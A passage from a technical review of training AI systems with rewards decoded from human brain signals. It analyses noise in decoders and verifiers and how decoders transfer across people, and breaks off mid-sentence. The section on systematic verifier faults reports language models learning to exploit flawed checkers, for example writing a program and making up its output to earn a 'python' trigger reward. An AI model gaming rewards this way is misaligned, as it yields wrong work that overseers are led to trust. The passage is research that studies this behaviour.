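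For comparison, Zhuang and colleagues also built an ordinary reward model. Three people compared 2,000 pairs of two-second driving clips, which took about ten hours. The driving score below has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for collisions. Each entry summarizes five trained models, tested in a simulated town not used in their training.

| Method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
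|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Reward model from human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

If the spreads are standard deviations over the five models, the brain term's lead over standard training in the braking task is almost four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Its lead over the human comparisons is well under one standard error. In the left-turn task, its lead over standard training is only slightly more than one standard error. So the brain term probably helped with braking, but there is no good evidence that it works better than human comparisons.

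It didn't obviously save time either. The braking scenario took each driver four sessions of about six minutes, or eight hours for all 20. That excludes the time spent fitting 64 electrodes and testing another 12 volunteers, whose data the researchers discarded because of motion sickness or lack of engagement.

It is also unclear what the image network learned. The supplement to *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* reports that, in recordings held back from training, scenes the network rated "high" produced a larger average EEG peak. The network was therefore predicting something real about the brain response, at least for these drivers, since the random split put recordings from the same people in both training and test data. But the network sees only the road, so it could do this by recognizing a braking car at close range, a rule that a programmer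 could write without any EEG. None of the baselines replaces the brain prediction with such a rule, or with a network trained on shuffled brain labels. The reward also applies the prediction at every step of the drive, although the researchers defined the response relative to the moment the lead car brakes.

### Decoded preferences for language models

Text makes the contribution of brain data easier to isolate, because a language model can often predict from the words alone which of two passages people will prefer. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used existing EEG recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from movie reviews. Its decoder was the language model Llama-3-8B, modified to output a single score. The decoder received each word along with features of the EEG signal recorded while the reader looked at that word.

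The correct answers came from the sentences' published sentiment labels. A positive sentence counted as preferred to any neutral or negative one, even though the readers had judged sentiment, not which sentences they liked. The decoder picked the "preferred" sentence in 82.9% of pairs, compared with 79.3% when it had only the text and 75.4% when random noise replaced the brain features. The brain features therefore improved accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over text alone. Pairing each sentence with the EEG from a different sentence would have been a stricter control than noise.

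The decoder's choices then trained GPT-2-large, an older and much smaller language model, to write positive reviews. Harada and Oseki used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the pairs without a separate reward model. For a chosen text $y_c$ and a rejected text $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right]\right).$$

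The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ in place of the reward model's score. The policy serves as its own reward model, so it is trained directly on any mistakes in the decoded pairs.

The policy trained on decoded pairs beat the untrained model when GPT-4o judged which review was more positive, and did about as well as policies trained on explicit human ratings or on the text-only decoder's choices. Harada and Oseki conclude that brain-derived feedback can match human feedback, but the text-only decoder's feedback did so too, without any brain data. The comparison used 506 pairs, so if the decoder's overall accuracy applies to them, the EEG corrected about 18. The pairs are also less varied than their number suggests, because they combine just 22 positive sentences with 23 others.

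Other researchers have used people's own judgments as the ground truth. Zhang and colleagues built a system that rewrites image prompts without training a second model. They had each viewer rate every image as satisfying or not, and discarded trials in which the viewer's answer changed on a second look. Their best decoder agreed with the ratings 81% of the time. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a 2026 dataset, is closer to how developers train reward models because its 21 participants compared pairs of answers. The answers came from models that handle both images and text, and researchers recorded the participants' EEG during the comparisons.

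Adding the EEG to existing reward models did not improve them. Real EEG did beat noise, but this is a weak test. In Harada and Oseki's experiment, adding noise made the decoder four percentage points worse than using text alone, so a signal can beat noise and still add nothing. A more promising finding is that the EEG was more informative about human preference labels than about AI-generated ones. If that holds up, brain data could be most useful on the pairs where human and AI raters disagree.

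Signals from cheaper equipment may work as well. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements and webcam-estimated gaze of online workers as they read pairs of chatbot answers. A predictor that used both signals matched the workers' stated preferences 64% of the time, compared with 55% for models that read only the text. The 64% is probably a little high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features partly by using the pairs they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

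Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO, and had GPT-4.1 mini score the answers from 1 to 10. Training on the text-only predictions raised the average score by 0.12. Training on the mouse-based predictions raised it by 0.35, but adding gaze cut the gain to 0.19, even though it had made the predictor more accurate. Training on the workers' stated preferences raised it by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues suggest that the predictions had an advantage because they came with a level of confidence, which stated preferences lack, and this let training concentrate on the clearest pairs.

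The judge may also be part of the explanation. In a check on 30 prompts with one of the eight models, GPT-4.1 mini scored the gain from both the text-only predictor and the full predictor at 0.47. Human raters scored the full predictor's gain at 0.38 but found that the text-only predictor made the answers worse by 0.41.

Chang and colleagues' predictor also has a practical limit that the navigation and driving networks don't. Its input includes the reader's mouse movements, so it can't score an answer until someone has read it, and every new round of training needs new readers.

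## How the errors of two models combine

The guidance network that Akinola and colleagues built was useful even when its labels came from a decoder that was right only about 60% of the time. A short calculation shows why this can work, how much data it takes, and which kind of error more data cannot fix.

### The multiplication rule

Suppose every action is either good or bad, scored as +1 or −1. Let $y$ be the truth, $h$ the person's judgment and $d$ the decoder's output. If the person is right with probability $a$, the product $hy$ is +1 with probability $a$ and −1 with probability $1-a$, so its average is $a-(1-a)=2a-1$. This average is the fraction of the signal that the person's judgment keeps, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses at random.

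Because $h^2=1$, the product $dy$ equals $(dh)(hy)$. If the decoder's errors are independent of the person's, and neither depends on the action, then the average of this product is the product of the two averages:

$$2a_{\text{total}}-1=(2a_{\text{person}}-1)(2a_{\text{decoder}}-1).$$

A person who is right 90% of the time keeps 0.8 of the signal. A decoder that reads the person's judgment correctly 65% of the time keeps 0.3. Together they keep 0.24, which corresponds to an accuracy of 62%. Counting cases also gives 62%, because both are right 58.5% of the time and both are wrong, with their errors canceling, 3.5% of the time. A third stage with 80% accuracy would leave 0.144 of the signal, or 57% accuracy.

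The result changes if the errors are related. For example, the person's mistaken judgments may be hesitant and produce a weak brain response. If the decoder reads those judgments correctly half the time, but is right 65% of the time overall, its misreadings cancel more of the person's mistakes and the combined accuracy is 65%. If it reads 90% of the mistaken judgments correctly, with the same overall accuracy, the combined accuracy falls to 57%.

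Most researchers measure decoder accuracy against programmed labels, so the published figures already include the person's errors. The 74% accuracy in Iturrate and colleagues' robot-arm experiment therefore leaves 0.48 of the signal (2 × 0.74 − 1) after both human and decoder errors. Multiplying by another factor for human error would count that error twice.

### What happens to the reward

Decoders rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. Let $m$ be the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, and pay 1 for "correct" and 0 for "error". A good action then earns 1 with probability $1-f$, and a bad one with probability $m$. If $r$ is the true reward and $\tilde r$ the decoded one,

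$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = m + (1-m-f)\,r.$$

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic answer checkers, gives the same formula. The multiplier $J=1-m-f$ is Youden's index. When the error rates $m$ and $f$ are equal, $J$ equals $2a-1$, and the values of $J$ for successive stages multiply in the same way. As long as $m+f$ is below 1, the better of two actions still earns more on average.

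Youden's index ($J$) can separate decoders that have the same accuracy. In Ehrlich and Cheng's study, decoders transferred from the cursor were almost as accurate as those trained on the robot, but caught only about half as many errors. Their figures imply a $J$ of roughly 0.21 for the transferred decoders and 0.37 for those trained on the robot.

The constant $m$ cannot reorder two actions in a single choice, but in a longer task it is added at every step, and the policy may control how many steps there are. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) shows how much a shift of this kind can matter. In the game CartPole, a policy earns +1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, up to 200 steps. Wang and colleagues randomly replaced some of these rewards with −1. At a noise rate of 0.7, the average reward per step is −0.4, so the policy does best by letting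 the pole fall at once. A neural-network version of Q-learning scored 17 out of a possible 200.

Its score rose to 186 when they corrected the rewards using the known error rates. For rewards of 0 and 1, the correction is

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-m}{1-m-f},$$

which equals the true reward on average. It adds no information, however. With rewards of ±1 and 62% accuracy, it turns each reward into ±4.2, so the average is right but single rewards are far noisier. The correction was less reliable in harder games. When Wang and colleagues had to estimate the error rates from the data, at a noise rate of 0.3, it raised the average score across five Atari games by 81%. One game didn't improve, and the score in another fell from 409 to 262.

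The guarantee about ranking also depends on having only two possible judgments. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) covers rewards with many levels, where random confusion between levels can change which policy is best. Suppose "poor", "good" and "excellent" actions have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a decoder classifies 60% of excellent actions as poor. Excellent actions then receive an average reward of 0.8, less than good ones.

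### The price in data

Averaging $n$ independent labels reduces random scatter by a factor of $\sqrt n$. If noise shrinks the signal to a fraction $J$ of its original size, detecting it as clearly therefore takes about $1/J^2$ times as many labels. Wang and colleagues proved a bound of this form for a version of Q-learning that uses corrected rewards.

| Accuracy, with equal error rates | Signal kept | Data needed, relative to perfect labels |
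|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 65% | 0.30 | 11 times |
| 62% | 0.24 | 17 times |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 57% | 0.14 | 51 times |

These are upper bounds up to a constant, so they are better for comparing decoders than for planning an experiment. By the same formula, Ehrlich and Cheng's transferred decoder would need about three times as much data as the one trained on the robot, even though the two decoders are nearly equally accurate. As accuracy falls toward chance, the amount of data needed rises steeply but smoothly, with no jump at 60%, so the accuracy at which a decoder stops being useful depends on how many labels the experimenter can collect.

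### Why a reward model can be more accurate than its labels

If a decoder that is right 62% of the time labels the same action 45 times, the majority label is right about 95% of the time. A reward model's training data seldom contains exactly the same action twice. But the model has far fewer parameters than a lookup table would need, so a label for one situation also changes its predictions for similar ones, and random errors partly cancel.

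The theory comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that item $x$ truly belongs in the "correct" class. The probability that its noisy label is "correct" is

$$\tilde\eta(x)=m+(1-m-f)\,\eta(x).$$

When the error rates are equal and below 50%, $\tilde\eta$ is above 50% exactly when $\eta$ is. A model that learned to predict the noisy labels perfectly would therefore make the same yes/no decisions as one that learned from clean labels.

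Natarajan and colleagues trained a standard classifier to separate two classes of points in a plane. Its accuracy was 90.8% with clean training labels and 88.5% after they flipped 40% of them. Results on real data were worse. On a heart-disease dataset with 270 cases, their noise-corrected classifier scored 83% with 20% of the labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped. On an image dataset with 2,086 examples, the same increase in noise lowered its accuracy from 82% to 63%. The theory guarantees recovery only with enough data, and these datasets were evidently too small for that much noise.

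Unequal error rates cause a different problem, which is easier to fix. Ehrlich and Cheng's transferred decoder would label about 65% of bad actions and 86% of good ones "correct". A second model that learned these frequencies and approved every action with more than a 50% chance of being labeled "correct" would approve all of them. The right cutoff is about 76%, halfway between the two frequencies. Natarajan and colleagues' remedy, which gives the two kinds of label different weights in training, has the same effect as moving the cutoff.

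A reward model trained on comparisons has no cutoff, but label noise compresses its scores. Two outputs whose true scores differ by 3 should produce a 95% preference for the better one. If the labels are right only 62% of the time, the observed preference is 61%, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.44. The better output still scores higher, but if training also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, the same penalty restricts the policy much more.

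Averaging also works only if the errors differ from one label to the next. If the errors in any two of $n$ labels have correlation $c$, the labels are equivalent to only $n/(1+(n-1)c)$ independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 45 labels above would be equivalent to about 8. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although the difficulty of the question may explain part of it. At 0.53, eight verdicts are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. They also report that nine leading language models, used as judges, gave the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

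### What a later model cannot recover

There is a general limit on what later stages can do. The mutual information $I(Y;D)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Suppose the truth $Y$ influences the decoder's output $D$, and the reward $R$ depends on the truth only through $D$. The data-processing inequality then states that

$$I(Y;R)\le I(Y;D).$$

No processing of $D$ can add information about $Y$. If good and bad actions are equally common, a judgment that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information about the truth. The decoder in the earlier example reduces the accuracy to 62%, which leaves 0.04 bits.

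A reward model can be more accurate than its labels without violating the inequality, because it learns from thousands of labels and the limit applies to the information in all of them together. It usually also has a second source of information. Akinola and colleagues' network received laser distances and the position of the goal, which help indicate whether a turn is good. The reward therefore depends on the truth through these inputs as well as through the decoder, so the inequality in this form doesn't apply.

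The inequality is also about how much information there is, not how it is used. A decoder that is always wrong preserves all the information about a yes/no judgment, but a policy trained directly on its output would learn the opposite of what the person wants.

### Errors that depend on the action

So far, every bad action has been equally likely to go undetected. Suppose instead that a decoder catches 90% of abrupt errors, such as a sudden jerk of a robot arm, but only 40% of smooth ones, such as a slow drift toward the wrong object. The policy receives a penalty of 1 for each detected error, and for simplicity there are no false alarms.

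One policy makes abrupt errors in 20% of its actions, so its average penalty is $0.2\times0.9=0.18$. Another makes smooth errors in 40% of its actions, so its average penalty is $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. The second policy gets the better score even though it makes twice as many errors. More data would make the two averages more precise but would not change their order. False alarms would widen the gap, because the first policy has more correct actions that the decoder could wrongly flag.

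Wang and colleagues' correction doesn't help if it uses a single average error rate. If half the errors in the calibration data were abrupt, the decoder's overall detection rate would be 65%. Dividing both penalties by 0.65 gives 0.28 and 0.25, so the worse policy still ranks higher. Separate rates for the two kinds of error would recover the true 20% and 40%, but someone would first have to notice that the distinction matters. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of automatic answer checkers, likewise argues that corrections for noise take error rates as inputs, while the effect of systematic errors depends on their pattern.

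The 90% and 40% are invented. In Xu and colleagues' maze study, the two detection rates were much closer, at 77% and 72%. A difference that small would mislead training only when two policies were already close. But those rates were for two kinds of mistake in one simple game, and a policy with more freedom of movement can make more kinds of mistake.

### Random errors in training with automatic checkers

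The best measurements of both kinds of error come from language models trained on mathematics and programming. A verifier program checks each answer against a known solution or a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers can deliberately add errors to the verifier and still measure the model's true performance. Here, a miss means that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and a false alarm means that it rejects a right one.

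For random errors, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of wrong answers $p$ changes during training with a common algorithm, which samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the model improves or gets worse. In this theory, as long as $J$ is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning and not the final result. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted reversal at $J=0$ when they trained a small model to write Python. But real training runs have limited length, so slower learning can leave the model with a lower score. At $J=0.3$ the model scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors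 were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 without noise.

Some models tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming tasks and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of answers to the same task. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89% reached with clean rewards, and with 30% it fell by 2 points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

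The errors were random, but their pattern still affected the score. Inverting 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while inverting 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 89.1%. Inverting a whole group reverses every comparison within it, but the intact groups are more numerous and outweigh it. Inverting single answers scrambles the comparisons within a group. However, Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a task came up. If a real verifier always misjudged the same task, its errors would not average out.

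Other results are less reassuring. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. Another study, with different training settings, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points.

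The most reassuring numbers may be unreliable, because completely random rewards ($J=0$) also raised a mathematics-trained Qwen model's score on the same test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

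### Systematic errors in the same setting

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two models, Qwen and OLMo, on sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer, and built particular faults into the verifier. The table gives the percentage of new problems each model solved on a single try. Before training, Qwen solved 21% and OLMo 16%.

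| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two trigger words had different effects because the models answered differently when they used them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of a mostly correct calculation. Soon nearly every answer earned the full reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up its output, so training reinforced a method that produced wrong results.

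The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. The "python" fault caused a collapse even though the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues also changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted them only on one side of the true value. It then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them consistently toward overestimates or underestimates.

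How consistently the verifier made an error also mattered. When it accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't learn to give them, and they learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Systematic wrong rejections were also fairly harmless. A verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, and Qwen got around it by answering in Chinese.

These faults are artificial and the task is narrow, but a verifier with natural faults also harmed training. Plesner and colleagues replaced the programming tests with a language model that predicted whether each answer would pass. The policy's best score was 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then fell while the judge's ratings rose. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the correct answers, so wrongly rejected answers cannot explain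 the difference. Each result comes from a single run.

Knowing the error rate is not enough to repair such training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers replaced the answer key with the model's own typical mistakes. A standard noise correction failed even when it used the true error rates.

### When the noisy labels train a reward model

These verifiers feed the policy directly, whereas Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested something closer to a full stack. A program used the true reward to compare pairs of clips of a simulated robot, and the researchers made a chosen share of its answers wrong. They then trained a reward model on those answers and used the reward model to train a policy.

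When 40% of the labels were wrong at random, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah still earned an average return of 309. When the same share of errors fell on pairs that looked alike and that the reward model was least certain about, the return was 0.04. At 10% errors, the two returns were 652 and 562, a difference about as large as the standard deviation between runs. Part of the harm at 40% may come from the training method, because it tries to find and reverse wrong labels and was designed for random errors. In most of the HalfCheetah tests, at least one method without this step did better.

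Errors that depend on the item can also do less damage than random ones. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model compare images from CartPole, and it chose the wrong image 46% of the time. The policy still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random (0 would be close to perfect). Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong answer hardly changes the reward. A brain decoder might benefit in the same way if trivial mistakes produce the weakest responses and are the ones it misses. The advantage disappeared on a harder task, in which a robot arm had to move a ball into a goal. The model was wrong on 46% of those pairs too, but the policy failed both with the model's labels and with randomly wrong ones.

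## Using a decoder on people it was not trained on

The calculations so far have treated a decoder's error rates as fixed, but those rates change when a new person uses the decoder. Most of the systems described above avoid the problem by calibrating a decoder for each participant. Calibration usually takes 20 to 30 minutes and can be tiring and monotonous (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2024, *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*). Learning a reward from hundreds of people would take hundreds of these sessions unless one decoder worked on everyone.

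### Why one person's decoder misreads another

A decoder learns which voltages, at which electrodes and at which moments, tend to follow an error, and all three vary between people. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in brain anatomy, skull thickness, resting brain rhythms and the mental strategies people use for a task. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the placement of the electrodes and their electrical contact with the skin. Together these differences are large enough to identify people. In one experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a network picked the right person out of 40 in 62.6% of cases, compared with 2.5% by guessing.

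Differences in timing between people can do the most damage to an error decoder. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues simulated an error response with a trough of −40 microvolts at 250 milliseconds and a peak of +50 at 320 (measured at the source inside the brain). Suppose a simple decoder subtracts the value at 250 milliseconds from the value at 320. It gets +90 and learns that a high number means "error". If another person's whole response comes 70 milliseconds later, the trough falls at 320 milliseconds, and part of an earlier, smaller peak falls at 250. The result is around −50, so the decoder labels the action "correct". The second person's response is just as clear as the first's, and a decoder trained on the second person's data would read it well.

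Some of the variation can be removed without any labels. Liu and colleagues describe a method called Euclidean alignment. If $X_i$ is one recorded trial, with a row for each electrode and a column for each time point, the method computes an average over all $n$ trials from the same person and rescales each trial with it:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i X_i^{\top}, \qquad \tilde X_i = \bar R^{-1/2} X_i.$$

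The method gives every person's electrode signals the same average strength and removes the average correlation between them. It improved most of the models Liu and colleagues tried on a dataset of imagined movements. But it mixes the signals in the same way at every time point, so it cannot correct a delay.

### Three tests that answer different questions

In a same-person test, researchers train a decoder on some of one person's recordings and test it on the rest, which measures how well it would work after calibration. A pooled test mixes recordings from many people and splits them at random, so the people in the test data are also in the training data. In a leave-one-subject-out test, the training data includes no recordings from the test person, as would be the case for a new user. Kim used this last design for decoders trained on the head-turn recordings.

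A "multi-subject" score usually comes from a pooled test, though it sounds like evidence that a decoder works on people in general. Li and colleagues call pooled tests "subject-dependent" and warn that they can greatly inflate accuracy. Some models fall from above 95% to about 60% on new people. Medical diagnosis is especially vulnerable because each patient has a single label, so a model that recognizes the patient can recall the diagnosis. That shortcut doesn't work for error decoding, since everyone produces both error and correct trials. But a pooled test still lets the decoder learn each test person's timing and anatomy, which it could not know for a new user.

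### The Tufts blood-flow study

Santaniello and colleagues, at Tufts University, ran all three tests on the same data. They recruited 25 people aged 19 to 27 and excluded two from the analysis because of technical problems or lack of consent to release their data. The three tasks were placing a block with a robot arm, landing a lunar lander, and playing Flappy Bird. Participants either watched a program do a task or did the task themselves, for a total of six conditions. Each person did three or four conditions, for two to five minutes each, and each condition had at least ten participants.

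In the episodes people watched, the program played well until a random moment and then badly for the rest of the episode. For the robot, "suboptimal" meant a smooth movement to the wrong place, and "worst-case" meant jerky movements or a dropped block. The researchers cut the recording into windows of five to seven seconds, because blood flow takes that long to respond, and summarized each window in 48 numbers. A small neural network classified each window as good or bad play.

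Models trained and tested on one person reached an F1 score of 0.79, but none of them worked on anyone else. The table gives the F1 scores of models trained on several people. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Condition | Pool that includes the person | Person left out | Left out, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, watching | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Robot, controlling | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Lander, watching | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
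| Lander, controlling | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Flappy Bird, watching | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Flappy Bird, controlling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

On new people, the models did no better than guessing. The 67% in the Santaniello and colleagues abstract is the pooled score.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on a little of the new person's data, here 20%, or at most about a minute of recording. Santaniello and colleagues report that this raised the average score by 16.9%, though the averages in the table imply about 13%. Both percentages are relative to a starting score at chance level, and the final score is only about five points above chance. If F1 is close to accuracy here, as it should be with balanced classes, an accuracy of 55% keeps 0.10 of the signal. By the rule in the previous section, a reward learned from such labels would need about 100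 times as much data as one learned from perfect labels.

The same applies to the version with three classes (good, suboptimal and worst-case), where the reported 41% gain is a rise in the average from 0.29 to 0.41, with chance at 0.33. It is also unclear how much the other participants' data helped, because the study did not include a model trained only on the new person's 20% for comparison.

### Could overlapping windows inflate the scores?

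The pooled scores may be too high because test windows may have overlapped with training windows. A new window began every one or two seconds, so neighboring windows shared 60% to 86% of their signal. Santaniello and colleagues used 60% of the data for training and split the rest between testing and validation, but they don't mention keeping overlapping windows in the same set. If they assigned windows at random, there was an 84% chance that at least one of a test window's two nearest neighbors was in the training data (ignoring the windows they discarded to balance the classes). That neighbor would nearly always have the same label, because every action after the program's failure counted as bad until the episode ended.

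The filtering could make this worse. It kept fluctuations as slow as one cycle in 17 minutes, longer than any of the tasks, so slow drift stayed in the recording. The average level of a window could then indicate roughly when it was recorded. A model could score well by memorizing the label for each stretch of the recording, without learning anything about how people react to errors.

The study's other models, which predicted how far each action departed from good play, show an even steeper drop. They explained about 80% of the variation in pooled tests but 1% in the most favorable condition for new people, which rose to 23% after fine-tuning on 30% of the person's data. Real differences between people could cause a drop like this, and so could leakage between overlapping windows. The same-person scores are also open to leakage, and the fine-tuned scores may be too, because the calibration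 and test windows came from the same short recordings. Splitting the data by episode would separate the two explanations, and other researchers could try it because Santaniello and colleagues have released their dataset.

### Error responses in EEG transfer better

Generic decoders for error-related potentials (ErrPs) have done much better on new people. The most favorable result in the review by Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues comes from Lopes-Dias and colleagues, who tested 15 people. Personal decoders detected 70.0% of errors and correctly identified 86.8% of correct periods. Decoders trained on the other 14 people detected 72.6% and correctly identified 87.9%. The two kinds of decoder did not differ significantly. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a decoder on 16 people and got 74% accuracy on ten others.

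Schönleitner and colleagues found that personal decoders had a balanced accuracy of 88.3% across 12 people, compared with 72.7% for the generic one. The personal decoders kept 0.77 of the signal and the generic one kept 0.45, so the generic decoder would need nearly three times as many labels to match them. Adapting it with labeled trials from the new person raised its accuracy to 84.3%. Adapting it with its own guesses as labels lowered its accuracy to 68.5% and helped only people for whom it was already more accurate than average.

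The two studies are more consistent than they seem. Lopes-Dias and colleagues also found that the generic decoder did worse than a personal one for some of the people who were easiest to decode, and better for those who were hardest. People with clear, consistent responses have more accuracy to lose with a decoder built for the average person, while people with weak responses may gain from its larger training set.

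Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues trained a decoder entirely on simulated data. They simulated 15 people with 1,200 trials each, varying the location, timing, width and height of the brain response. The decoder's balanced accuracy was between 62.7% and 72.9% on four validation datasets, which included real recordings of people playing a snake game. That is no better than other generic decoders, but this one required no calibration and no data from earlier participants.

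A new task causes some of the same problems as a new person. Iturrate and colleagues found that decoders transferred between two experiments always did worse than decoders trained on the new experiment, until the researchers corrected for the difference in response time. Accuracy then reached about 81%. In *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification*, Ren, Kumar and colleagues (2024) pretrained a network on existing ErrP recordings, fine-tuned it on a small amount of data from a new task, and reported about 78% accuracy across tasks. Accuracy was 71.8% on people left out of training, compared with 78.7% when the training and test data came from the same session.

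These results are much better than the Tufts ones, but the signals and tasks also differed. A decoder can look for an ErrP at a known moment, whereas the blood-flow models had to infer good or bad play from a slow signal over a long stretch.

### Large pretrained models

A newer approach is to pretrain a large network on thousands of hours of unlabeled EEG from many people, usually by hiding parts of the signal and training the network to reconstruct them. Researchers call the result an EEG foundation model. In principle, its training data covers so much variation between people that the model needs little or no calibration for a new person.

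The only direct test on error responses is in *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten of these models on 58 tasks, including detecting ErrPs in people watching a moving cursor. On people left out of training, balanced accuracy ranged from 48% to 53%, where chance is 50%. Most of the models also scored close to chance in a pooled test on people they had seen in training, with a range of 48% to 54%. So this result can't be evidence that the models do worse on new people.

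The test was also very small, with six people and at most 40 trials of each kind per person. In the main comparison, Lu and colleagues froze the pretrained network and trained only a simple classifier on its output, but fine-tuning the whole network didn't help, with the pretrained models scoring between 49% and 53%. Ren and colleagues appear to have used the same six-person recordings as one of their three datasets, which suggests that a decoder designed for the task can find a signal in them.

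*EEG-FM-Compass* has no ErrP task, but it includes two datasets of a related response, the P300 (called the P3 in the driving study). Liu and colleagues compared training on other people's data with training on a small sample from the new person, and for the P300, other people's data worked better. On one dataset, EEGNet trained from scratch reached a balanced accuracy of 78% with other people's data and 69% with a tenth of a session from the new person. On the other dataset, the figures were 72% and 71%.

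Imagined movements showed the opposite pattern. On one dataset, a traditional method scored 56% with other people's data and 76% with fewer than 30 trials of each kind from the new person. The P300 is more like an ErrP than imagined movement is, since both are brief responses to an event. These results therefore give some reason to expect generic error decoders to work reasonably well.

Comparisons of pretrained models give much less reason to expect pretraining to close the remaining gap. The best pretrained model in *EEG-FM-Compass* had about 4 million parameters, but its average rank was not significantly better than that of EEGNet, which has about 2,000. Liu and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger models. Lu and colleagues found that larger models, and those pretrained on more datasets, tended to rank higher, so it is still unclear whether scaling up helps. Even so, a higher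 average rank over dozens of tasks doesn't improve a reward much if the model detects errors no better than chance.

### Errors that belong to a person

When a reward is learned from a transferred decoder's output, how the decoder fails matters as much as how often. A person whose response comes 70 milliseconds late today will have the same delay tomorrow (slower changes within a person are a separate problem). The decoder therefore makes the same kind of error on that person's responses each time, and the errors don't average out over their labels.

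Suppose $K$ people each provide $n$ decoded labels for one kind of robot movement. Let $\tau$ be the spread between people in the decoder's bias toward that movement, and $\sigma$ the random scatter of single labels. The standard error of the average label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}}.$$

More labels per person shrink only the second term. With $\tau=0.2$ and $\sigma=1$, 1,000 labels from each of five people give a standard error of 0.09. Twenty labels from each of 50 people give 0.04, with a fifth as many labels in total. An experimenter with a fixed budget should therefore recruit more people, at least if each one doesn't need a long calibration session. More people don't help if the decoder makes errors in the same direction for everyone. The reward model also cannot separate a decoder's bias about one person from that person's real taste, since both appear as a consistent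 difference in that person's labels.

### Unequal weight between people

Pooling decoded labels also gives some people more influence than others. If person $i$ approves of a movement, write $d_i=+1$, and if they disapprove, $d_i=-1$. A decoder with equal error rates and accuracy $a_i$ for that person produces an average label of $(2a_i-1)\,d_i$. The pooled reward for the movement is then
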